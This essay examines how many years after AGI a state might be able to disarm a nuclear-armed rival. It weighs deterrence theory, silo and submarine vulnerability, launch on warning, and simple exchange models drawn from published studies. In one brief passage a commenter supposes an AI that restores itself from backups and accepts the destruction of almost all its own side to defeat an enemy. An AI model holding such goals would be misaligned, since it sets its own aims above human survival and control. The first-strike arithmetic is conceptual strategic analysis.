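# How Long After AGI Could a State Disarm a Nuclear Rival?

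## What disarming a nuclear rival would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people; superintelligence is AI far beyond that. Writers on AI and security disagree about what the first state to have either could do to a nuclear-armed rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring complete dominance, even over a nuclear-armed adversary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power that upends the nuclear balance. Goldstein and Salib (2025) replied in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race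 will not rule the world.

Much of the dispute is about timing. A state with far better technology might well find a way to disarm a rival eventually. If that takes months, the rival may have no chance to respond, but over ten years it can rebuild its forces, catch up in AI or negotiate.

### Deterrence and the second strike

A state deters an adversary by convincing it that acting would do it more harm than good. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would survive. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia. The United States has an economy about fifteen times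 larger and far superior conventional forces, but it has limited leverage over anything Russia cares about enough to take nuclear risks for.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage, it is a disarming first strike, which strategists also call a splendid first strike. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the harm from retaliation. The line between the two is partly political, because someone has to decide how much damage is acceptable. The blogger pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker willing to lose a city or two faces a much easier task than one unwilling to lose any.

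A state can have a large military advantage and still be unable to disarm a nuclear rival. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries widely while their nuclear deterrents still work, for instance through a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A state with this power could win proxy wars and push rivals out of contested regions. Here, a decisive advantage means a lead large enough to impose terms on every rival, including the nuclear-armed ones.

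### How nuclear powers protect their forces

States rely on four main kinds of launcher, each with its own way of surviving an attack.

Silos are hardened underground launchers in fixed places that a rival can find by satellite. Their survival depends on numbers and readiness. The United States spreads its land-based force over 400 silo missiles with one warhead each, so an attacker has to hit 400 silos to remove 400 warheads. A state can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China appears to be moving the same way. According to the Pentagon, it has loaded more than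 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and its early-warning satellites can reportedly get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes of a launch.

Nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles (SSBNs) survive by hiding. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and builders work hard to make modern submarines quiet. An attacker that missed even one submarine would still face dozens of warheads. Britain normally has one SSBN at sea with about 40 warheads. An American SSBN has 20 missiles and carries 80 to 100 warheads, based on Kristensen and Korda's average of four to five per missile.

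Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry and launch ballistic missiles. Russia and China have them. The United States does not, and Winter-Levy says this is because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways. Crews can keep the launchers moving and hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. But pimpale points out that Russia and China keep them in garrison in peacetime, where they are as exposed as silos and much easier to destroy.

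Bombers survive by dispersing or taking off in time. They are vulnerable on the ground, where Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's in 2025. Russia's bomber fleet went from about 67 aircraft to about 60, and during the year Russia spread many of those across additional airbases.

The smaller nuclear powers use fewer of these methods. Britain depends entirely on submarines, and France on submarines and aircraft. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from their launchers. India has long done the same but may now put about a dozen warheads on a submarine for occasional patrols. The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026.

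| State | Land-based missile launchers | Submarine missile launchers | Aircraft | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 324 (silo and mobile) | 208 on 13 SSBNs | 60 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 400 (all silo) | 280 on 14 SSBNs | 65 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 775 (475 intercontinental) | 72 on 6 SSBNs | 20 | 620 | about 34 |
| France | none | 64 on 4 SSBNs | 50 | 290 | 280 |
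| United Kingdom | none | 64 on 4 SSBNs | none | 225 | 120 |
| India | 88 | 16 on 3 SSBNs | 48 | 190 | about 12 |
| Pakistan | 126 | none | 36 | 170 | none |
| Israel | 50 | 20 on 5 diesel-electric submarines | 50 | 90 | none |
| North Korea | number uncertain | none operational | none listed | about 60 | none |

The launcher columns for Russia and the United States cover only long-range forces. The stockpile column also includes shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has about 1,800. Some submarines are unavailable at any given time, since two American boats are usually in long-term maintenance and Britain and France each have one of their four in overhaul.

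These are outside estimates, and they have become harder to check since New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the same stockpile figure as the table for each state, but the same researchers lead both counts, so the match does not independently confirm the figures. Among the large arsenals, China's is the hardest to estimate. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. They also doubt that the military normally holds many warheads, given Xi Jinping's purge of its officers. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads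 by 2030, so a state planning to disarm it in the early 2030s would have to plan for a larger force than the table shows.

An attacker might have to disarm more than one country. An attack on the United States would, on paper, commit Britain and France to its defense through NATO, and in July 2025 the two countries declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

### Three routes to disarming a rival

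Lalwani, in the 80,000 Hours interview, lists three ways to take away a second strike.

An attacker can disarm a rival by destroying its nuclear forces. To do this, it must locate every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and airfield and hit them all at nearly the same time, since any forces that survive the first minutes may fire. The amount of searching depends on the victim's alert level. In a calm period, according to pimpale, the only targets in unknown positions are a handful of submarines at sea. Once the victim raises its alert level, more submarines leave port and the mobile launchers scatter.

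The attacker can instead block the order to launch. This means attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people and links a state uses to decide on and order a launch. Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons are not networked and cannot be hacked directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Success also depends on what the crews do if they lose contact with their commanders. A state that has delegated launch authority in advance, or built a "dead hand" system that fires unless someone keeps cancelling it, can retaliate even if its capital is cut off.

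The third possibility is to intercept the missiles after launch. Missile defence removes the need to find anything in advance, but it has to work within minutes against whatever the victim launches, including decoys.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to help with all of these at once: better sensors to locate submarines, tiny drones to sabotage weapons and command systems, and robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. The combination matters because each route catches some of what the others miss. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the victim has N warheads ready to use, the strike destroys a fraction d of them, the attack on command stops a fraction c of the remainder, and defences intercept a fraction i of what is launched. The expected number that arrive is

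N × (1 − d) × (1 − c) × (1 − i).

If the rival has 600 warheads and the attacker uses one route that works 90 per cent of the time, 60 arrive. Two such routes reduce that to 6, and all three reduce it to 0.6. This is why pimpale regards missile defence as the element that makes the scheme viable, because it lets the attacker tolerate an imperfect strike.

The formula makes disarming a rival look easier than it would be, though. Even if an average of only 0.6 warheads get through, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one does, assuming each succeeds or fails independently. They would not be independent, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, so one missed submarine would launch dozens. A single software flaw in a defence system could also affect every interceptor. Combining routes means more to build, and a plan that needs all three cannot work until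 the slowest is ready.

### What the clock measures

Breakout time is the time from gaining a sufficient lead in AI to fielding the ability to disarm a given rival. Public debate often starts counting at AGI instead, but the two starting points can be far apart. If two states reach AGI within three months of each other, for example, the first may not have a useful lead. pimpale's estimate of two to five years runs from a sufficient lead, and the scenario behind it assumes AI that automates most office work and programming but is not necessarily superintelligent.

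The size of a lead is also different from the time needed to use it. When Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, he means how far one state is ahead of the other. If the leader is seven months ahead and needs three years to build what it wants, the rival spends most of those three years with AI at least as good as the leader had at the start. For a short lead to be decisive, either the leader must get its weapons very quickly (Aschenbrenner suggests superhuman hacking, which needs little construction) or the lead must grow. It might grow, since better AI speeds up the work on still better AI. Much of the disagreement about fast dominance is about that feedback.

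As of December 2026, the feedback is only partial. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have begun to make new discoveries in mathematics and physics. Developers already use AI widely to write code, which pimpale considers the best-established way AI speeds up research. But people still have to run many of the experiments and pass the results back, which limits the speedup. The United States leads China by seven months, according to pimpale, who warned that the lead could easily reverse. The true gap may be wider because the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released, but there is no public sign of a lead of years.

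Once a sufficient lead exists, five stages follow, and AI does not speed them up equally:

- **Design.** Engineers work out the sensors, weapons and software. This is mostly cognitive work, where AI should help most.
- **Testing.** Prototypes have to meet real oceans, real rockets and real weather. Simulation can reduce the number of trials, but someone still has to run the rest.
- **Production.** Factories have to make the systems in the numbers required, which for interceptors or satellites could be many thousands.
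- **Deployment.** Crews have to put the equipment in orbit, at sea or near its targets, and keep it working there.
- **Confidence.** A leader has to believe that the whole thing will work the first time. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Nobody can rehearse the full attack, so some doubt would remain however good the system was.

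Amdahl's law describes how much time a programme saves when only part of it speeds up. If AI speeds up that part by a factor s, the programme's new duration is the time for the part AI cannot speed up, plus the original time for the rest divided by s. For example, suppose a ten-year programme has six years of design and analysis and four of testing and construction. Making the design and analysis ten times faster would cut the total to 4.6 years, and even if that work took no time, the programme would still take four years. To shorten it further, AI would have to speed up the physical work too, which is why robot factories are so important to Aschenbrenner's argument.

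Current weapons programmes give some idea of how long the physical stages take without such help. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has had more failed test launches than successful ones. America's Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule, and the first of its new Columbia-class submarines will not go on patrol before 2031. Britain began building its Dreadnought submarines in 2016 and expects the first in service in the early 2030s. These are peacetime projects with little urgency, and poor management explains part of the delay, so a more urgent, better-run programme could be faster.

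What matters to other states is the response window, the part of the breakout time in which a rival can notice the threat and still act on it. Suppose breakout takes three years, the rival recognises the danger after eighteen months, and its quickest effective countermeasure takes six months to put in place. The window is then one year, from month 18 to month 30. A rival that notices at month 31 is too late, even though the attacker is still five months from being ready.

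Secrecy therefore shortens the window without making the weapons arrive sooner. pimpale compares covert and open build-ups. A covert build-up denies the rival time to adapt but fails if spies uncover it, while an open one might persuade the rival to give in without a war but lets it start on countermeasures early. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the mere pursuit of a strategic monopoly could also tempt rivals into sabotage or attacks on data centres. Rivals who fear such a monopoly may act before the breakout clock has started.

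## Arguments from deterrence theory

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably could not disarm a nuclear rival. If so, rivals would have less to fear from the leading AI state. His argument appears in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He intends it to hold for anything from current AI to superintelligence, so it rests on how nuclear deterrence works rather than on a forecast of particular weapons.

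### From a contest of strength to an auction in risk

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not because of their destructive power alone. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on how its forces compared with its rivals', and so on its population, economy and allies. Now a country with a secure second strike can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities.

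Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction. Each state bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, and the side losing on the battlefield can keep bidding. The result depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger.

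Fearon infers, mainly from the example of North Korea, that even explosive economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 per cent of the United States'. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. They still cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons, and nobody has invaded it.

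The example supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, that wealth alone does not cancel a deterrent. Nuclear weapons are not North Korea's only protection. It could badly damage Seoul with conventional missiles alone, as Fearon acknowledges, and it has China as an ally. The example also does not show whether a much richer state could buy technology that would cancel a deterrent.

To do that, Fearon argues, the leader would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. He thinks an attack on the command system could only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government during the delay.

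### What even a superintelligence could not do

Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence tend to turn into "Calvinball", the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. One person suggests that AI could hack a nuclear command system. Another replies that the defender could disconnect the system from outside networks. The first then suggests that AI could brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that. But he argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary, and racing to get it first would make little sense. He asks instead what would remain difficult for any intelligence, however great.

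- **Physics.** AI cannot break physical laws. This excludes little by itself, though it does matter in particular cases. Goldstein and Salib point out that physics limits how much usable information about a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater.
- **Randomisation.** If a general picks a line of attack by flipping coins in private, nobody can work out the choice in advance without seeing the coins. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a related point about war in general: opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time.
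- **Complexity and missing information.** Some outcomes depend on so many interacting details that nobody could collect the data to predict them. Fearon puts a disarming strike in this class, since an enormous number of things have to go right at once.
- **Organisation.** A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, production processes, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree about them.

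These limits are real, but some are weaker than they appear. Randomising a mobile launcher's movements makes them hard to predict, but an attacker that can watch the launcher continuously does not need to predict them, so the defender still depends on gaps in the attacker's sensors. The organisational limit assumes that people run the factories, which Aschenbrenner rejects. Fearon's list gives good reasons to expect that disarming a rival would be hard and slow, but it does not establish that it is impossible. He says only that high confidence in such a strike is "not likely".

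### Whether the search is computationally impossible

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, goes further than Fearon. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that theoretical computer science rules out the battlefield awareness a disarming strike would need. The review *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) identifies two independent arguments in the book.

One argument is that sensors malfunction and enemies plant false signals, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to discount. The analyst cannot get that theory from the data, because any evidence for it would be open to the same doubts.

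The other is about computation. To locate hidden launchers, a computer has to combine the readings of many sensors into one consistent picture, a task known as sensor fusion. If the sensors detect 100 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30. More data would exclude many of them but would also make the calculation larger. Geist argues that the demand for computing grows faster than anyone could supply it, so even a calculation that would eventually give the right answer could take too long to be useful to a commander.

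The computational argument fails as a proof. Lin notes that it applies to the worst possible battlefield, and that real ones may be much easier. He adds that a nearly optimal answer often takes far less computing than an optimal one. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, argues more bluntly that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI, because it mostly describes fully general solutions as the problem grows without bound. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is hard in the worst case, but software has solved cases with tens of thousands of stops. An attacker also needs a method that works only for the rival's actual forces, which in China's case include six SSBNs and several hundred land-based launchers.

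Geist's side can reasonably reply that the defender helps to set this problem, and can use decoys and deception to push it towards the worst case. Approximation is also less useful to an attacker than to a delivery company, which can accept a route 2 per cent longer than the shortest one. A strike that misses 2 per cent of a 600-warhead arsenal leaves 12 warheads. So complexity may explain why the last few per cent of a rival's forces would be so hard to find, even if it does not make the whole search hopeless. Winter-Levy, who agrees that the technical problem is very hard, told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go as far as Geist.

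The argument about bad data seems stronger, since extra computing cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. AI could also help the defender. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a second review of the book, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as AI that generates elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. The defender also knows its own forces, so it can test countermeasures against a simulated attack, as Lin observes, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are.

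An attacker can still respond to bad data by building more and better sensors. How long that takes is an engineering question, and past forecasts have been too optimistic. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that militaries would be able to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of the new century. That period has ended, and no military is known to be able to do this.

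### Why an attacker needs extreme confidence

Even with a system that seems able to find everything, the attacker must still rely on thousands of steps that it has never tried together. If 1,000 steps must all succeed, and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding, the whole plan has only a 37 per cent chance of working. Raising each step to 99.99 per cent brings the plan to about 90 per cent. Backups would improve these odds, but only if they do not fail for the same reason as the equipment they replace, which the attacker would normally check with a full rehearsal. Fearon contrasts this with air traffic control, which is also very complex but runs every day, so people can find and fix its faults.

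Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for how confident an attacker has to be. Let p be the probability that the strike disarms the victim, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The attacker's expected gain is

pV − (1 − p)D − I.

If waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero, striking pays only when

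V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

If D = 100 and I = 1, the threshold at p = 0.9 is about 12.2, so winning would have to be worth roughly an eighth of the damage from retaliation. At p = 0.99, the threshold is about 2.0, or a fiftieth of that damage. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts the required value of winning by a factor of six, so the hardest engineering improvement also matters most to the decision.

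A leader should also put a lower probability of success, p, into the formula than the AI system reports. Suppose the system reports a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that the report is worthless and the strike would fail. Then p is about 0.89 and the threshold rises to 13.4. Doubt about the system matters far more here than the 1 per cent risk it reports, and more computing power would not necessarily remove that doubt. Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The plan worked, but a quicker Allied response could have encircled the attackers. In his view, AGI might have identified Germany's best option, but that option would still have been a gamble.

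A leader can trust a new technology too much or too little. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a "hype period" early in a technology's life, when users think it works better than it does, and a possible later "trust gap", when it works better than they think. In a hype period, a leader might strike before the state is able to disarm its rival. In a trust gap, a state could hold a working first-strike system for years without daring to use it. The breakout time engineers would measure could therefore be quite different from the one a rival experiences.

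The weakest assumption in the formula is that waiting is harmless. In a severe crisis, each side may fear that the other is about to strike. If waiting has an expected loss W, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − p)D − W) / p. With W = 10, the threshold at p = 0.9 falls from 12.2 to 1.1. This fits the view of Fearon, who thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if that fear were mistaken.

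Tan's paper is about the race to AGI, and its result there is much less comforting. If a badly built AGI would ruin everyone, the damage falls equally on the state that deploys it and the state that waits. D then doesn't affect the decision, and a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. But Tan assumes that the winner dominates its rivals completely, including militarily. If the loser keeps its second strike, winning the race is worth less, and any state that tries to gain more by force faces D again.

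### How much damage is too much

The formula treats all failed strikes as the same outcome, even though one might leave five warheads and another 300. Whether that difference matters is an old dispute in nuclear policy, which Winter-Levy summarised for 80,000 Hours.

On the assured-destruction view, which is more common among academics, a strike that destroys 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons achieves nothing useful, because the United States would still be devastated if the other 10 per cent got through. The damage-limitation view has long been US government policy. Its supporters think that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. They also argue that a state able to limit the damage can make more credible threats, which would give it an advantage without firing a weapon.

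The table applies both views to the same strike, on the assumption that a failed strike still destroys nine-tenths of the victim's force. After a failed strike, the attacker still suffers 100 units of damage on the assured-destruction view, but 10 on the damage-limitation view.

| Probability that the strike disarms the victim | Value needed if failure costs 100 | Value needed if failure costs 10 |
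|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

An attacker who believes in damage limitation is about as willing to strike at 90 per cent as a believer in assured destruction is at 99 per cent. The view a leader takes also affects what counts as success. In the earlier example of a 600-warhead rival, where an average of 0.6 warheads got through, a leader who could not accept a single explosion would succeed only 55 per cent of the time. One who could accept two would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. (Both figures assume, as before, that warheads survive independently.)

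The choice of deterrence theory can shift the date of a decisive advantage by years. Suppose an attacker could destroy 90 per cent of a rival's forces after three years of work but needed ten years to reach 99.9 per cent. Given the same estimates, someone who believes in damage limitation might call the advantage decisive in year three, while someone who believes in assured destruction would wait until year ten and might expect the rival to have rebuilt its forces by then. A threatened state cannot know which view the attacker's future leaders will take, so it would be prudent to plan for the shorter time.

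### Dominance without disarming

Fearon's argument is about whether a state with nuclear weapons can survive. States also want other things, and a state that leads in AI might deprive a nuclear-armed rival of many of them without changing the nuclear balance.

A nuclear rival's interests abroad are probably the easiest to take. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They expect that a United States that lost the AGI race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent some direct attacks on the states that have them. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukraine's strikes on targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces, Iran's missile attacks on Israeli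 cities, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. None of these attacks led to the conquest of a nuclear state, so they are compatible with the auction, but they show that a good deal of violence can occur without anyone being willing to bid.

A patient leader could make many small demands of its rival, none of them worth a nuclear war. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes this argument using Taiwan as an example. The United States could build up overwhelming conventional forces and use propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in a humiliating defeat. Deniable attacks on Chinese industry and military research could widen the gap between the two countries. The plan's main weakness, according to the essay, is that nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far. The rival's leader may put up with a great deal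 and then overreact to a small provocation. Superhuman persuasion might help, but a government with good AI advisers of its own would be harder to manipulate.

A state might also get a nuclear rival to give in largely by outgrowing it economically. The same essay describes a scenario in which the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories, while Russia, with little ability to compete in AI, has only its nuclear weapons as a source of influence. The Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal intact, partly under the strain of an arms race with a richer opponent. North Korea is a counterexample, since it has survived decades of extreme poverty. Both cases are consistent with the idea that nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion but not from political collapse. This route would be slow unless the economy grew at unprecedented rates, and the leading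 state would have no control over when, or whether, its rival gave in.

Other critics think Fearon relies too much on the weapons people can already imagine. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and they compare the gap that could result to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. They list "unknown unknowns" among the weapons that could undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues respond to Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence by arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

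This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims certainty, and it is a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes. But it doesn't help estimate how soon such a weapon would arrive. Unless the new weapon were pure software, someone would also have to test it and build it in quantity.

Finally, some leaders may care less about losses. They have a small D in the formula, so they need a smaller lead before they attack. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the extreme case of an AI that could restore itself from backups and might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if its enemy lost everything. The essay's author agrees that tolerance of damage matters, and thinks an authoritarian state would have fewer qualms than a democracy. Fearon answers that strategists have argued about reckless leaders since the nuclear age began, and that the remedy is a stronger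 second strike. That remedy works against a leader who tolerates moderate losses, but not against one who is indifferent to them.

Even complete military superiority may not produce obedience. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, though not for lack of military power. He doubts that a nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its own monopoly. However, Afghanistan and Iraq are weaker evidence about threatening a disarmed rival with annihilation, which is simpler than occupying and governing a country.

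### The speed of advantage and the speed of adaptation

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China, with its own AI industry, could probably keep its deterrent. Russia could lose its influence through economic decline, and the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disempower. On this account, nuclear weapons give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop AI and strengthen its forces.

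Winter-Levy and Lalwani propose comparing how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. Winter-Levy calls this the critical question in the 80,000 Hours interview. If the advantage comes faster, a window of vulnerability opens, even if AI is progressing fairly slowly. If the threatened states adapt faster, the leader keeps improving but never gets a usable first strike.

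The comparison depends heavily on what the rival can see. Suppose the leader spends 36 months filling an ocean with sensors. Its rival notices after 6 months and needs 18 more to respond, so it is ready a year before the network is. Suppose instead that the leader takes 3 months to write software that extracts far more from the satellite images it already has. The rival learns of this in month 12 and needs 6 months to respond, which leaves it exposed for 15 months. These figures are invented, but Winter-Levy draws the same distinction between large construction projects, which change the physical world and give other states warning, and a leap in the ability to process intelligence, which could be almost invisible.

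The state that is adapting has several advantages. It can use simple measures such as netting, decoys and faster launchers, and does not need AI as good as the leader's. Because the attacker has to be confident that a disarming strike would work, the defender only has to create doubt. Winter-Levy also expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the leader down even if the technology changes overnight. But bureaucracy slows defenders too, and some of their quickest responses are dangerous. For example, letting junior commanders launch on their own authority makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

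*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that new weapons did not overturn deterrence during the Cold War because they arrived gradually enough for the other side to respond. It contends that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers.

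Deterrence theory identifies three conditions that matter, which are how confident an attacker can be, how much damage its leaders would accept, and whether the victim notices in time. It does not establish whether AGI would produce a jump of that kind. Fearon writes that his arguments do not depend critically on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives. For the same reason, they cannot be used to estimate how many years after AGI a state could disarm a rival, which requires figures for actual forces, sensors and factories.

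## Calculations of a disarming first strike

Analysts have tried for decades to calculate how many weapons would survive a disarming strike, usually with an exchange model. The analyst lists the victim's launchers, assigns the attacker's warheads to them, estimates the chance that each warhead destroys its target, and counts what is left. The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs.

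The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known claim of this kind in "The End of MAD?" (2006), where MAD stands for mutual assured destruction. They argued that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia or China (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*). Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, rejected the idea that a surprise attack could destroy all of either country's retaliatory forces. Even pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike practical, says the 2006 calculation relied on several optimistic assumptions.

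### How accuracy made silos vulnerable

A silo cannot move, so the attacker only has to hit it accurately enough and soon enough. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They attribute the increase to better missile guidance and more accurate submarine navigation.

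In the standard textbook model, raising a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 9 to 90 per cent without changing its yield requires cutting the typical miss distance to about a fifth. At the old accuracy, the explosion would have to be about 120 times as powerful, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would have needed 49 submarine warheads in 1985 and needs two now. In Lieber and Press's example of 200 silos, the total falls from 9,800 warheads to 400.

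Those 400 warheads would leave two silos standing on average. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 200 silos is 13 per cent. A third warhead for each silo would raise that chance to 82 per cent.

AGI would save an attacker little time in destroying silos, because accurate weapons already exist. pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions the new land-based MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Accuracy may also make leaders more willing to strike. Lieber and Press note that attackers can now destroy some targets with low-yield or even conventional weapons, and pimpale thinks very small warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

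Since 2017, the number of silos has changed more than missile accuracy has, because of China. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China has needed very little certainty that it could retaliate in order to consider its deterrent effective. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), China had about 155 warheads for its land-based missiles around 2010, and about 50 of the missiles could reach the continental United States. China's force is now several times larger, so Wu's 2010 result no longer describes it.

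China's new fields contain more than 300 silos. Some may be empty, but an attacker that could not tell which would have to hit them all. Aiming two warheads at each of 300 silos would take 600 warheads, about a third of what the United States deploys. On average, about three silos would survive such an attack, and some of those might be empty. The silos would use up many of an attacker's warheads but might save few missiles. They would protect China much better if it could fire the missiles before the attack landed.

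### Launch on warning and alert levels

If all 300 silos hold missiles and China waits out the attack, about three missiles survive. If there is a 10 per cent chance that China launches on warning, the average number available for retaliation rises to about 33. That average is misleading because the attacker would face either about three missiles or all 300. Even with perfect accuracy, the attacker would still have a one in ten chance of facing the whole force.

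The attacker therefore needs to give the victim too little time to respond. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the flight time of long-range missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. They calculate that the president must order a launch at least nine minutes before impact for every American silo missile to get away. American doctrine also requires radar to confirm an attack that satellites have detected. In the case most favourable to the radar, the president has 14 minutes to decide after confirmation of an ordinary missile attack, but only two minutes if the attacker uses hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for radar to detect early. Fetter and Sankaran are not sure this matters much, because Russia or China would need hundreds of gliders and the United States could accept confirmation from a second set of satellites instead.

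Submarines close to the victim's coast could be quicker. pimpale estimates that their missiles could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. But 600 warheads would fill six to eight American submarines, about half the fleet, and all of them would have to be in position at the same time. If China's satellites can deliver an alert within three to four minutes, its leaders would have about six minutes left before impact. They could act in that time only if they had made most of the decision beforehand, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

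The victim's alert level has an equally large effect on mobile launchers. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a state has 100 launchers and an attacker can destroy 99 per cent of those in garrison but only half of those on the road. About six would survive if ten were on the road in peacetime, compared with about 40 if 80 were on the road in a crisis. An attacker's best chance therefore comes when relations are calm, which is also when its leaders have least reason to take the risk. pimpale accepts this and treats an attack without a preceding crisis as the most technically feasible kind.

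### Searching for a launcher on the move

Once launchers leave their garrisons, the attacker has to search for them. If a launcher travels at speed v, and the attacker last saw it a time t before the warheads land, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)².

Doubling either the speed or the time quadruples the area. The time t includes the age of the last sighting and the missile's flight time.

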